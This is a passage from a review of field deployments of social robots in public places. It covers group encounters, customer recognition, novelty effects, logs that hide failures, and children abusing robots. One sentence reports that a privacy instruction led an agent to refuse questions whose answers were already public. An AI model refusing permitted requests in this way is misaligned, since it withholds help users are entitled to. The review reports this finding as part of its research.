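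| People recognise a microphone. | They took it for a button or a control and tapped it or picked it up. |
| People talk to the robot without touching it. | They touched its face and head, and one tried to roll the head. |
| People near the robot have come for the robot. | They leaned on its microphone stand to take photographs of the church, or stepped into the area with its cables. |
| People notice the robot. | They walked past without seeing it. |
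| Someone who is happy to use AI will use the robot. | One visitor used ChatGPT on a phone but did not want other people to see them using AI. |

Some of these can stop a robot that would otherwise have worked well. The microphone was an array, which picks out a voice by comparing the sound reaching several microphones in a known arrangement. Moving it during a conversation disrupts the comparison, and tapping it adds loud noise. The team had put it near visitors to improve speech recognition, but this also meant visitors could touch it.

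The sign is an example of a study changing what it measures. Visitors approached the sign before the robot, and Blair and colleagues think the sign's wording was too technical. A commercial robot might not need such a sign, so the problem might not occur in ordinary service.

The evidence is one person's field notes from three days, some written afterwards, with no video. The team avoided recording because they thought asking for consent would make people behave less naturally. The notes are good evidence that these behaviours happen, but they do not show how often. For example, people filming the robot may have affected half its conversations or only two.

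### Purposes that passers-by invent

Unlike the church robot, the trash barrel robots in New York had no sign, because Bu and colleagues wanted to see how people would react without an explanation. The team deployed them for 20 hours at two plazas in 2022 and 2023. For *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), Bu, Fischer and Ju analysed the ten hours at Astor Place in Manhattan and identified 274 interactions. They also interviewed 65 individuals or groups.

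The robots were meant to collect rubbish, but some people mistook them for something else. A French couple thought the barrels were a prank and played along, and another person first took them for an art project. Fourteen people raised concerns about the cameras. One man, who asked passers-by who was responsible, pulled a robot over, and the researchers think he associated it with surveillance.

These beliefs affected how people used the robots. One man assumed the barrel was following its own route, so he looked at his phone until it came past and then quickly threw his rubbish in. Another person thought the robot was asking for rubbish and waved some at it to get its attention. A detector that responded only to waving would have missed the first man.

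People also read unintended meanings into the robots' movements. When a barrel wobbled on uneven ground, some took it as a "yes". A woman who asked whether she could throw something away treated the robot's approach as permission. When one barrel deliberately bumped the other to free it, a girl asked whether they were fighting.

Hidden operators drove both robots, so poor navigation or perception software did not cause these misunderstandings. Replacing the operators with a better computer model would not automatically have prevented them. However, the operators could not see or hear the robots' recordings live, so they missed some requests that a robot with good speech recognition might have answered. The interviews also over-represent people who liked the robots, since those who disliked them tended to leave or refuse.

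### What better speech and language models change

Exploratory and out-of-domain interactions accounted for about 1.5 points of the Directions Robot's two-point gap. Better speech recognition and a large language model should improve these interactions most. If these technologies had raised the scores for both types to 6.5 and left the mistaken starts as they were, the overall score would have been 6.0.

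Language models have made robots better at small talk. *Conversations with Andrea* (Heisler and Becker-Asano, 2025) describes a humanlike robot that ran on ChatGPT-3.5 in the Mercedes-Benz museum in Stuttgart for six days in 2023. Of 4,436 requests, 36% were personal questions, such as the robot's name or favourite food, and 18% were greetings, thanks and goodbyes. Only 13% concerned cars or the museum. The Directions Robot could not have answered most of these requests, but they were ordinary conversation for Andrea. Another 10% were about speaking a different language, usually German, because Andrea understood several languages but replied only in English. That mismatch is fairly easy to fix, and the team has since given Andrea a multilingual voice.

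Andrea had no assigned task, so visitors could not really go off topic, but they did with a voice system that had a specific job. *How to Make Museums More Interactive?* (Kucia, Grabek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answered spoken questions at an art exhibition in Warsaw for a month. It searched a collection of documents about the exhibition and passed the best matches to a language model along with each question. Another language model, used as a judge, classed only 142 of the 727 questions (20%) as being about the exhibition. Nearly a third of the questions were incomplete, mainly because the system treated a pause as the end of the question, although most needed only small corrections.

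The judge considered 60% of the answers relevant to the exhibition. Kucia and colleagues present this as a strength because so few of the questions were relevant to it, but someone who asks about something else may not want an answer about art. The answers' average relevance score was only 2.66 out of 5. A language model can thus replace "Pardon me?" with a fluent but unhelpful reply, which is harder to find in a log than "Pardon me?" is.

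Some questions also need information the robot does not have. In *Next-Gen Museum Guides* (2025), visitors asked a guide robot an average of 7.29 questions, of which 3.71 were within its knowledge base. Many of the others were about artworks or details missing from the museum's data. The museum could add this information, but better language skills would not supply it.

Models that interpret video may help robots start fewer interactions by mistake. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of another trash barrel robot in a university café. A hidden operator had deliberately steered the robot towards people whether or not they seemed interested, and 64 of 106 approaches ended without anyone using it. Simple software picked out moments when someone glanced at the robot or when it came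 within 1.2 metres of a person. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the robot should approach, leave or keep testing the person's interest.

In the 108 usable clips triggered by a glance, the model chose a suitable action 73% or 74% of the time, depending on the method, but described the person's behaviour correctly in only 60%. Newer models may do better, but some of the difficulty lies in the situation, since experienced operators disagreed about what to do when it was unclear whether a person had noticed the robot. The test used recordings, so it could not show how people would have reacted to the model's choices.

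Other problems at the church have little to do with language. A better model cannot detect a face hidden behind a phone or make someone comfortable talking to a robot in public. Blair and colleagues suggest inexpensive remedies, such as gluing down the microphone, labelling the equipment and showing visitors on a tablet what the robot has heard. They also recommend a more entertaining sign that explains what the robot is for. The pilot did not test any of these changes, and its own sign had kept some visitors away.

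## What goes wrong when people come in groups and come back?

The Directions Robot usually had to handle one short conversation at a time. RoboCafé, a robot arm that makes coffee and chats with customers, also had to track who was talking and whether it had met them before. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot's three weeks in a Johns Hopkins University building, where it worked on weekdays from 11am to 6pm. The researchers excluded three of the 15 days because of their own set-up mistakes, such as leaving the kiosk screen off. On the other 12 days, 108 customers placed 148 orders.

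### How the robot tied a conversation to an order

A customer started at a touchscreen, scrolled through a consent form and typed a name and an email address. Anyone who refused to be recorded could not order. The customer could then order up to four cups, choosing from three coffees in two sizes.

Each conversation began when a customer placed an order. The software then switched on the microphone, and the robot greeted the customer. A small language model classified each transcribed remark as being about the order, the robot or small talk. The software used the robot's current step to answer questions about the order's progress. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote all other replies, using the order, the customer's facial expression and the last 20 turns. The software closed the conversation soon after the drink was ready and the camera no longer detected anyone at the counter.

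The researchers compared two styles on different days, and each had its own rule for when the robot replied. In the social style, the robot made small talk and answered anything it heard while a face was visible. In the task style, it kept the conversation to the order and first used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the speaker was addressing it. It then answered only greetings, remarks about the task and remarks clearly addressed to it.

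After each conversation, the small model wrote a summary and saved it under the customer's email address. The software checked the address on every new order against the saved ones. If it found a match, the robot greeted the person as a returning customer and had the earlier summary as context.

This design assumed that each order involved one customer and one conversation, and that customers would type the same address every time. Pineda and colleagues knew that this was a simplification. They left out face recognition because of concerns about consent and data storage. They also left out group tracking and speaker identification, partly to see how often real encounters would violate these assumptions. Afterwards they used video to work out who had placed each order and who had been with that person.

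### Groups at the counter

Almost half of the orders (46%) involved a group. The team counted an order as a group order only if a companion joined within 80 seconds of the robot's greeting and stayed until the end. Companions who joined later or left early didn't count, so the true share is probably higher.

| | Solo orders | Group orders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 80 | 68 |
| Remarks the robot answered (median) | 2 | 8 |
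| Words in those remarks (median) | 6 | 43 |
| Robot turns (median) | 3 | 10 |
| Orders with any conversation | 65.0% | 86.8% |
| Orders where talk continued after the drink was ready | 20.0% | 50.0% |

Groups seem to have got much more out of the robot, but the software attributed every remark to the customer, so a friend's "I can't stand decaf" could end up in the summary under the customer's email address. Some of the groups' extra remarks may have been friends talking to each other, especially on social days, when the robot answered almost anything it heard.

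One group placed five orders in 16 minutes, each by a different member. One member also stood by during three of the others' orders. The software opened a new conversation for each order, as if the five were strangers.

Pineda and colleagues conclude that a robot needs a "contextual interaction state", an up-to-date record of who is taking part and in what role. Counting visible people is not enough, because some of them may only be walking past. The researchers also call for "explicit interaction life-cycle management", which means the robot should track when a social encounter starts, pauses and ends separately from the orders, so that ordering a second coffee does not automatically start a new conversation.

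Groups are also more likely than lone people to approach a robot. In *Human Group Presence, Group Characteristics, and Group Norms Affect Human-Robot Interaction*, Fraune, Šabanović and Kanda (2019) analysed video of 2,714 people passing Robovie, a humanoid robot that gave directions in a mall in Osaka. About 15% interacted with it. The rate was 3.8% for people alone, 18.5% for people in groups of similar age and 37.8% for people in mixed-age groups, many of them families. People in these groups also stayed longer than people alone.

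More than half of the passers-by were alone, but at these rates they made up only about 15% of the people who interacted with the robot. A test with one participant at a time would leave out most of its users.

People were especially likely to interact if someone from their own group had just done so. Seeing only strangers use the robot did not have this effect. However, the study counted anyone who came close enough for Robovie to start talking, so a parent waiting beside a curious child could count as a user. Families may also have had more time, since, as Fraune and colleagues acknowledge, they were more likely to be at the mall for leisure. For someone planning a test, the cause matters less than the fact that the robot mostly met groups. A researcher typed in the destinations that people asked for, so the study did not test speech recognition in groups.

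Groups can also form in front of the robot. Preusse, Skulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Together We can Figure It out*, observed 346 people around a Pepper robot outside a campus café. People in groups spoke to it more often than individuals did, and people in groups that formed on the spot spoke to it more often than those who had arrived together. The second comparison is partly circular, because the researchers identified newly formed groups by seeing people talk to others they had not come with, which selects talkative people. But the study shows that people can become a group after they arrive, so a list of group members made at the start of an encounter can soon be out of date.

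### Who is speaking, and to whom?

Better sensors can help a robot work out who is speaking. *BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, 2026) used a microphone array to measure the direction of a voice, then marked that direction on the camera image given to a vision-language model. The model's accuracy at naming the speaker rose from 54% to 74% on 9,498 utterances from recorded group conversations.

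Its accuracy at naming the person addressed rose by only about two points. The transcript alone gave between 52% and 62%, depending on the recordings, and no visual input did clearly better. The direction a voice comes from also helps little when two people talk from the same side, as friends crowded at a counter might. On recordings of such pairs, direction alone picked the right speaker 59% of the time, while software that tracked people's lips and faces was right 95% of the time.

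A person's head direction is a useful but sometimes misleading clue to whom they are addressing. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) simulated conversations between two people and a language-model agent, including sentences that could have been meant for either listener. Telling one model which way the speaker was facing raised its accuracy at identifying the addressee from 56% to 99.5% when the speaker faced the intended listener, but lowered it from 55% to 9.2% when the speaker faced the other listener.

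The misleading case is probably common at a coffee robot, because friends may chat while watching the arm work. The study used three fairly small open models, and stronger ones might make better use of the conversation so far. But the researchers deliberately removed clues from the wording of these sentences, so even a strong model would sometimes have to guess or ask.

Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by giving people fixed roles. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* describes an android at the Osaka Expo, ERICA, that sat with two visitors and asked them to talk one at a time. Another exhibit there used two small robots, one with a remote operator. Some visitors turned to talk to the other robot, whose microphones were not in use, and the conversation stalled when it said nothing.

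### Customers whom the robot did not recognise

Fifteen of RoboCafé's customers came back at least once, making 40 return visits. The robot recognised them on 16 of those visits, and it once matched a customer to another person's email address. Identifying customers by name would not have worked much better, since 28% of orders had a junk name or only initials, and six of the 15 repeat customers gave a different name every time.

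The most frequent customer came on 12 days and typed new gibberish for both name and email on each visit. The robot greeted this person as a stranger every time and stored their conversation summaries under unrelated addresses. If they ordered once a day, they account for 11 of the 24 return visits on which the robot failed to recognise a customer. In that case, it recognised the customer on 16 of the other 29 return visits, or 55%, so the method failed almost half the time even without this person.

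The lookup worked as designed, but it relied on people in a hurry for coffee to type an address correctly, and they gained little by doing so. Another coffee robot identified people more directly in two studies. In *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), it suggested each person's most frequent order. In *Faulty Coffees* (2026), the system checked each participant's number, and the robot offered regulars their "usual". Scanning a number avoids typing mistakes, as did the card reader on Valerie, an early robot receptionist, but it works only for people who have enrolled or carry a suitable card.

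Pineda and colleagues call their requirement "persistent person grounding", meaning that the robot should establish who someone is before it uses anything it has stored about them. This ability is separate from memory. If the robot fails to recognize a regular customer, that person hears the wrong greeting. A false match is more serious because it could reveal one customer's earlier conversation to another.

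Face recognition would probably have identified the customer who typed gibberish, but they may have typed it to avoid being identified. It would also have required the robot to store people's facial features, perhaps including those of companions who had never used the consent screen. A voluntary code or loyalty card would let customers choose whether to be identified, but it would miss everyone who didn't bother to use it.

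Even when an agent recognizes people correctly, it can reveal one person's private information to another. In another part of their simulation, Al-Ratrout and colleagues gave the agent personal profiles of both people in the room and had one of them ask about the other. In 45.3% of its answers, one model used details that the other person had not revealed in the conversation. Instructing the agent to protect privacy reduced this, but the strictest instruction also made it refuse questions whose answers were already public. A coffee robot that remembers past conversations could make the same mistake by asking a customer about a job interview in front of their boss.

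### Did returning customers lose interest?

RoboCafé's customers talked less when they came back. The robot answered at least one remark in 84.3% of first visits but in 50% of return visits, and the median number of answered remarks fell from 6 to 0.5. This looks like a novelty effect, in which interest fades as people get used to a system, but there are several other explanations.

One is the timing of the two conversation styles. The team had planned to switch between them about every two days, but after the exclusions, all the social days fell in the first two weeks, and the third week used only the terse task style. Return visits came later than first visits, so more of them probably took place in that style. On task days, the robot did not start small talk and did not answer some of what people said. The measure counts only remarks that the robot answered, so it could have fallen even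 if customers had talked just as much. The timing also makes it hard to interpret the drop in orders from a median of 13.5 on social days to 8 on task days.

The 50% figure also depends heavily on a few people, since three customers made 22 of the 40 return visits. If the other 12 repeat customers talked to the robot on 15 of their 18 return visits, about the rate for first visits, then the three regulars talked to it on only five of their 22. This hypothetical split would produce the same 50% even though most returning customers had not lost interest.

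Regulars may also have come alone more often, and solo customers talked less. Because the robot treated most returning customers as strangers, it gave them little reason to continue an earlier conversation. A novelty effect is still possible, since someone who orders coffee on 12 days may well keep coming for the coffee after losing interest in the chat.

A fairer test would compare the same people's first and later visits under the same style and include remarks that the robot ignored. RoboCafé also logged those remarks, but no one can tell from the log who made them.

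### When the log records a success

A customer visiting in a group found the robot's volume knob while fiddling with it. On a later visit, in the third week, they switched off the loudspeaker shortly after ordering and left it off. The next day they told the robot to stop talking, then turned the sound off while it was replying. On both days, the software kept recognising speech, generating replies and logging them as spoken, though nobody could hear them.

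Customers who came later on those days also met a silent robot. Pineda and colleagues discarded the videos recorded while the sound was off. That makes sense in a study of conversation, but a study of reliability would need to count those visits as failures.

*RFM-HRI* (2026), which presents a collection of recorded robot failures, distinguishes errors from failures. An error is a wrong state inside the system, while a failure is a departure from the expected service that a user can observe. In the loudspeaker case, the speech recogniser and the language models could work properly while the customer got no answer, so a search of the log for malfunctioning software would have found nothing.

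The customer records were misleading in a similar way. Going by email addresses alone, RoboCafé would have counted about 131 customers and 17 return visits, including the false match. The video showed 108 customers and 40 return visits, so a manager with only the robot's records would have underestimated return visits by more than half.

An accurate log can also omit what the user needed. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that recommended wine in a supermarket. One customer asked where to find the recommended bottle, but the robot could only name the general category, which left two shelves to search. The customer gave up and chose a different wine. A count of completed recommendations would include this one as a success.

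In another of their cases, a conference robot hit a user with its arm while gesturing. The user had been standing close to scroll through options on the robot's tablet, and the robot carried on talking. Axelsson and colleagues describe individual cases from their own experience, so, like the field notes from the church, they give no failure rates.

The last of the four requirements from RoboCafé, "interaction observability", addresses this problem. A robot should check whether its actions have the intended effect on the people in front of it, as well as whether its software is running. To check its loudspeaker, it could simply listen for its own voice. RoboCafé muted its speech-recognition microphone whenever it talked, to avoid picking up its own speech, so its dialogue software could not detect that the loudspeaker was silent. Pineda and colleagues derived all four requirements from this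 one deployment and have not yet tested a robot that meets them.

Other mismatches are harder to detect automatically. A sound check would not show that five orders came from one group of friends, and software that separates voices would not show which speakers belonged together. To correct the records, the researchers had to watch the videos and work out who the customers were, who was with them and where each encounter began and ended. The videos also record companions and passers-by, so checking the robot's records raises some of the same privacy concerns as recognising its customers.

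## How does use change once the novelty wears off?

RoboCafé's customers talked to the robot less on return visits, but three weeks of data could not show whether they were bored. Results varied widely among longer deployments. Many visitors still used a robot receptionist at Carnegie Mellon University daily after nine months, while most people who tried a coffee robot in an English housing complex used it only once.

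When people say that use of a robot has declined, they may be referring to the number of daily or weekly users, the length of their visits, the return rate (the share of users who come back), or the kind of use, such as asking for directions, chatting or typing nonsense for fun. One of these can change while the others hold steady. A robot in a railway station might serve 50 people a day for years even if nobody used it twice.

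### Nine months with Valerie

The robot receptionist, Valerie, began operating in November 2003 in a booth near the entrance of a university building in Pittsburgh. It had a cartoonlike face on a screen that could turn towards people. Visitors typed their questions, and it answered aloud with directions, weather forecasts or news about its fictional life. Writers from the university's School of Drama had given it a boyfriend, a difficult mother and hopes of becoming a lounge singer, and the story developed over the academic year.

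Kirby, Broz and colleagues found in *Designing Robots for Long-Term Social Interaction* (2005) that many visitors kept using the robot Valerie daily over nine months, but that few interactions lasted more than 30 seconds.

Such short visits do not necessarily mean that people were bored. People with a real need for the Directions Robot, in the Microsoft building, stayed for an average of 26 seconds, so a simple question may take only half a minute. A visit that short leaves little time for a robot's life story, but *Believable Robot Characters* (Simmons, Makatchev and colleagues, 2011) reports anecdotally that many people came back to follow the stories of Valerie and its successors, and that some became emotionally attached.

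According to Simmons and colleagues, Valerie failed to understand about a quarter of what people typed. If these failures were independent, someone who typed three lines had a 58% chance of encountering at least one (1 − 0.75³). In a later analysis of conversations with the university's robot receptionist, 77% of users who had begun with a greeting kept trying after the robot failed to understand them, compared with 67% of those who hadn't greeted it. These figures don't measure whether users came back another day.

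One of these replies listed the few things Valerie could do and said the robot could not help with anything else. The writers had meant Valerie to be naïve and pleasant, but people found this reply snide or even hostile, and they heard it so often that it dominated their impression of the robot. A regular user would have heard it far more often than someone in a one-hour test.

People kept using Valerie every day, which counts against the idea that they lose interest in a robot once the novelty wears off. However, a university entrance has a constant supply of visitors and new students, who may have replaced people who lost interest. Newcomers probably do not explain all of the continued use, because some people did come back for the story.

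In October 2005 the university replaced Valerie with Tank, which had a new face, voice and life story but mostly the same hardware and software. Simmons and colleagues analysed 197 interactions with Tank from five weekdays in March 2008, about 39 a day. From January 2009 to June 2011, Tank averaged 27.5 interactions a day. Use seems to have declined slowly, but the researchers may not have counted interactions the same way each time, and the longer average may include weekends and holidays. Even so, people were still using the robot more than 25 times a day on average several years after it arrived.

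### Newcomers and regulars may want different things

An experiment with Valerie suggests that a feature can affect new and returning users differently. For nine weeks, the robot used facial expressions and head movements to appear happy, sad or neutral on different days. Simmons and colleagues report how many times the average user typed something in each condition.

| | Neutral | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
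| Weeks with few visitors | 4.19 | 3.49 | 3.74 |
| Weeks with many visitors | 3.33 | 3.92 | 3.79 |

In busy weeks people typed more when the robot showed a mood, and in quiet weeks they typed less. The researchers suggest that busy weeks brought more first-time visitors, who found a moody robot interesting, while regulars understood it more quickly and needed fewer turns.

This evidence is fairly weak. The team did not identify which visitors were new, and used the number of visitors as a rough guide. The differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.03 in quiet weeks and 0.05 in busy ones). But if the explanation is right, a trial in the robot's first week would have made a moody robot look better, because it made conversations longer, and would not have shown the opposite effect on regulars.

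### Two trials in Japanese schools

The children at one Japanese elementary school lost interest much faster than Valerie's users. Two Robovie robots, the type of humanoid that gave directions in the Osaka mall, stood in a corridor near the first- and sixth-grade classrooms for nine school days over two weeks. Children could play with them during breaks and hear simple English phrases. The children wore name badges with wireless tags, which let the robots record who was nearby.

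On the first day, children pushed one another to get close to the robots and shouted at them. The crowd soon thinned, but during the first week someone was nearly always playing with the robots. In the second week the robots were often alone, and by the end no children were around for half of the available time. The children who still came played in much the same way as before.

The early crowd may not have left only because the novelty wore off. The robots' developers thought the first day had raised the children's expectations too high, and that the robots could not cope with so many children at once. Some children may have left because they could hardly reach a robot and were disappointed.

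The trial also measured how well children understood six English phrases. Time spent with the robots in the first week had no significant effect on their improvement, but time spent in the second week did. Perhaps children could hear the robots better once the crowd had gone, or perhaps the ones who kept coming were keener on English. A one-week trial would have found strong interest in the robots but no significant effect on learning.

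In a later trial, the developers put one Robovie in a fifth-grade classroom of 37 children for two months, during the 30-minute break after lunch. They added features to hold the children's interest. The robot called children by name, showed more of its behaviours to those who had spent longer with it, and eventually told them "secrets", such as its favourite baseball team.

This time someone was nearly always with the robot for the first two weeks, and use then declined gradually over the next five. The extra features may have helped, but how much is unclear because the trials also differed in the number of children, the location and the time available. Attendance also rose for reasons unrelated to the design. More children came on rainy days, when they could not play outside. More also came in the last two weeks, after their teacher told them the robot was leaving, although many of these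 children only watched.

### Curiosity without a need

Adults can also use a robot out of curiosity without wanting the service it offers. *Waarom hebben sociale robots in de supermarkt (nog) geen succes als wijnadviseur?* (Hindriks, van de Sanden and colleagues, 2024) describes a Pepper robot that recommended wine in a small Amsterdam supermarket for three weeks. It stood beside the wine shelves, asked customers about their preferences and showed them three bottles on its screen. Of the 1,396 customers the team observed, 265 used the robot and another 582 stopped at it without using it.

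The team also recorded who bought wine. The figures for customers who bought none come from subtracting the wine buyers from the total.

| | Customers observed | Used the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bought wine | 222 | 44 (20%) |
| Did not buy wine | 1,174 | 221 (19%) |
| All | 1,396 | 265 (19%) |

People who bought wine were hardly more likely to use the wine robot than people who did not. Hindriks and colleagues conclude that curiosity was the main reason for using it. Some of the 221 may have wanted wine and found nothing they liked, but it is unlikely that most did.

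The 131 users who filled in a survey gave the robot an average of 3.81 out of 5, and 3.77 for usefulness. These high scores are weak evidence that people will use the robot next month, because the users had just tried something new and many of them probably hadn't needed wine advice in the first place.

The published figures combine all three weeks, so they do not show whether use fell. They do show that much of the interest had little to do with the robot's purpose, and one would expect such interest to fade. Hindriks and colleagues also suggest why demand would remain low after the novelty had gone. Most customers in this small shop already knew which wine they wanted, some took the cheapest, and people may prefer a human's advice about something as personal as taste. A larger shop with a wider selection might have more customers who need help.

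### People also leave because the service is bad

The Furhat robot in *Faulty Coffees* had a better chance of attracting regulars. It spent five weeks in the bistro of a housing complex for people over 50 in Stockton, England, where residents could have one free coffee a day. The researchers wanted to test whether the robot's little stories would keep people coming back, but too few returned to answer the question.

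Basil served 44 coffees to 32 participants. One person had four, two had three, five had two and 23 had one. That adds up to 43 coffees and 31 people, so the breakdown may have missed one person who had a single coffee. Residents also lost and shared loyalty cards. If someone replaced a lost card, the system would have counted one person as two, while a shared card would have made two people look like one returning customer.

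About a quarter of participants came back. The housing complex had a limited number of residents, so once the curious ones had tried the robot, few newcomers replaced them, unlike at Valerie's entrance.

It would be easy to conclude that the residents got bored. The bistro staff did describe the robot as a "shiny new toy in the corner" that people tried once, and they doubted that residents would have tried it if the coffee had cost a pound. But the interviews also revealed several other reasons for not returning:

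- **No regular need.** One resident was "not a big coffee drinker", and another wanted one only now and then.
- **Breakdowns.** The coffee machine broke in the second week and was out of use for some time. One resident got no coffee because the robot could not hear them, and another because they took their cup away too early.
- **Noise.** At lunchtime, when the bistro was busiest, the residents and the robot struggled to hear each other. Some residents gave up and left when it repeated itself.
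- **Slow service.** A member of staff who had used it a few times found it quicker to make their own coffee.
- **An unsuitable menu.** The machine made espresso, cappuccino and macchiato, but staff thought most residents knew only black and white coffee.
- **The tablet.** Residents had to answer questions on a touchscreen while the coffee brewed. The text was too small for some, and others were not used to touchscreens.

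The remedy depends on why people stopped using the robot. New conversation topics might help if people are bored, but they will not help someone who cannot hear the robot or who never got a coffee. Louder speech and a simpler menu could address those problems, but will not bring back someone who only wanted to see what the robot was like.

Comparing people whose first visit went well with people whose first visit failed could help separate these causes. If both groups rarely return, breakdowns are probably not the main problem. If the first group returns much more often, fixing the faults should help. The Stockton data are too sparse for this comparison. The researchers interviewed only five participants and two staff, and the count of 32 covers people who were served, so it may leave out residents who tried and got nothing.

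A previous version of the coffee robot did better. In *Feeding the Coffee Habit*, it spent six weeks in a common room for staff and postgraduates at Heriot-Watt University, where 53 people signed up and the system recorded 186 interactions. That is about 3.5 interactions per person signed up, compared with 1.4 coffees per participant in Stockton, although the 186 include interactions with people who had not signed up. The university users were probably more comfortable with technology, and a four-person support team was on site to fix faults. In Stockton, the researchers had to make repairs remotely or ask bistro staff for help. Both robots were new to their users, so novelty alone cannot explain the difference.

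The university study also shows how losing participants can distort a final survey. Of the 53 people who signed up, 21 completed both the first and last questionnaires, and 15 of those 21 (71%) said they would keep using the robot. The share of all 53 who wanted to continue could be anywhere from 28%, if none of the other 32 did, to 89%, if all of them did. But people who had stopped using the robot had less reason to fill in a questionnaire about it.

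Regular users had complaints that a first-time visitor would not have. Six of the 21 (29%) said the robot repeated itself from one visit to the next, and one objected to being told every day where to put their loyalty card. Repetition makes this initially useful instruction annoying by the tenth visit, even though the robot is working as designed.

### How averages hide a decline

When curious visitors stop coming, average measures of use can improve. Suppose that 90 curious people visit a robot in its first week and stay for 20 seconds each, while 10 regulars stay for 60 seconds each. The mean visit lasts 24 seconds. In a week a few months later, the same 10 regulars come but only 10 curious people do. The mean is now 40 seconds, although each group stays as long as before and the number of visits has fallen by four-fifths.

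The mix of users also affects measures of reliability, as it did with the Directions Robot. If the robot in this example gives a satisfactory answer to half of the curious visitors, who ask it all sorts of things, and to 90% of the regulars, who know what it can do, its overall success rate depends on the share of users in each group.

| | First week | A few months later |
|---|---|---|
| Curious visitors | 90 | 10 |
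| Regulars | 10 | 10 |
| Mean length of visit | 24 s | 40 s |
| Total time in use | 2,400 s | 800 s |
| Satisfactory visits | 54% | 70% |

The success rate rises by 16 percentage points with no change to the software. A team that had released an update in the meantime might wrongly attribute the rise to that update. The median length of visit also rises, from 20 to 40 seconds, so using it instead of the mean would not solve the problem.

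Regular users can also get better at using a robot. One user of the university coffee robot said they had learned where to stand and how to speak to it. If regulars learn like this and people who struggled stay away, the success rate rises even if the robot hasn't improved.

Reporting the number of visits next to every average would reveal the decline in this example. Reporting first, second and later visits separately, and following the same people over time, would be better still. That requires the system to recognise returning users, and in RoboCafé's records more than half of return visits were not recognised as such.

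### What a short trial can get wrong

A short trial is likely to overstate interest, especially where the robot will serve the same limited group for a long time. The crowd on the first day at the school was mostly gone by the second week. At a busy entrance with many newcomers, total use may fall much less. A short trial can also understate interest if early faults put people off, as they may have done in Stockton.

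It may also overstate playful probing, in which people say strange things to a robot to see what it will do. People may do this more while they are still finding out what the robot is, so a system that gets a lot of nonsense in its first week might get less later. But the evidence for this is thin. Simmons and colleagues classified the 197 interactions with Tank in March 2008, almost two and a half years after it started work, by topic, with some interactions having more than one.

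| Topic | Share of interactions |
|---|---|
| The robot itself | 31.0% |
| Where to find a person or place | 30.5% |
| Only a greeting or goodbye | 20.8% |
| Weather | 11.2% |
| Gibberish | 9.1% |
| Insults | 4.0% |
| The user | 3.6% |
| Date and time | 2.5% |
| Other | 2.5% |

In 2008, people still asked Tank about itself as often as they asked for directions, and they still typed gibberish and insults. There is no matching count from Tank's first weeks, so this behavior may have been more common at the start. Some of the people typing gibberish were probably new to the building, so the probing may have continued because new people kept arriving.

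Experience with a robot can even encourage people to probe it. During the two-month school trial, after the first excitement had passed, some children discovered that if they covered Robovie's eyes, it would push the obstacle away and say that it could not see. Many other children then tried it too.

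## Why do people obstruct and attack robots, and what reduces it?

The children who covered Robovie's eyes to hear it complain were playing a harmless game. In an Osaka shopping mall, children also blocked a Robovie to see how it would react, but some went on to kick and punch it.

*Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) uses "robot abuse" to mean persistently blocking a robot's path, physical violence and abusive language. Stopping in front of a robot once out of curiosity doesn't count, though it can turn into abuse. This definition doesn't require the robot to feel anything, and neither does the broader one used by the researchers who interviewed the Osaka children, which covers "infringements on roles robots play or human-like characteristics" (quoted in Improbable Research's *little kids versus slightly bigger robots*, 2015).

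Some people interfere with a robot to play, and others to test its limits. At the church with the Furhat robot, a group kept going off topic until the robot ended the conversation, and Blair and colleagues report that one member of the group then insulted it. Other people object to the robot's owner or to the technology, and some steal. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a NAO robot offered free gifts to passers-by, and several people stole from it or handled it aggressively, but nobody did this to a human making the same offer.

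Which remedies could work depends on why someone is obstructing or attacking the robot. If the robot stops reacting, a bored child may leave, but a protester who wanted to stop the robot has achieved that goal.

### The Osaka mall studies

In a 2015 study described in IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues had a remotely operated Robovie 2 patrol the mall. When someone stood in the robot's way, it politely asked them to step aside. If they stayed, it moved off in the opposite direction. Children often blocked it on purpose, especially when in groups with no adults nearby. Some then insulted, hit or kicked it. One child called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle.

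The researchers used these observations to build a statistical model that estimates the risk of abuse from how long the interaction has lasted, how many pedestrians are around, and whether the people present are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, which roughly separates adults from children. A simulation of pedestrian movement helps the robot predict abuse. If the risk is high, the robot heads for a taller person or a busier area, where an adult might step in.

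This reduced the number of abuse cases in the mall, but Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that the robot had to interrupt its task to escape. A robot could avoid all abuse by staying away from people, so a fair test of escape also has to measure how much work the robot gets done. The height rule could also make the robot avoid people who want to use it, because a seated wheelchair user may be below 1.4 metres, and so are most young children who mean no harm.

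Nomura, Kanda and colleagues then asked children why they abused the robot. Over 13 days in the mall, they obtained valid interviews from 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused it, including by physical contact. Most said they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed abusing it. Seventeen (74%) described it as human-like and only three (13%) as machine-like. About half thought their actions were stressful or painful for the robot. The team also reported this last result in a weaker form, that about half believed the robot could perceive the abuse, which a child could believe without thinking that the abuse hurt it.

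These answers count against the idea that a more human appearance protects a robot. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies that found people feel more empathy for robots with more human-like features. If that empathy reliably prevented violence, most of the children who hit Robovie would have seen it as a machine, but most did not. Human-like reactions may even have made the abuse more fun, since many of the children wanted to see how the robot would respond.

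However, the team interviewed only children who had abused the robot. If 90% of the children who left it alone would also have called it human-like, children who saw it that way would still have been less likely to abuse it. The interviews show that a human-like appearance is not enough to stop a child, but we can't tell from them whether Robovie would have been abused more or less as a plain box on wheels.

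### A safety rule that anyone can exploit

A mobile robot in a public place has to stop for people, because a collision could injure someone. Its sensors can detect a person in its way but not whether that person is about to move or intends to stay. Waiting is the safe response in both cases, so anyone can block the robot by standing in front of it.

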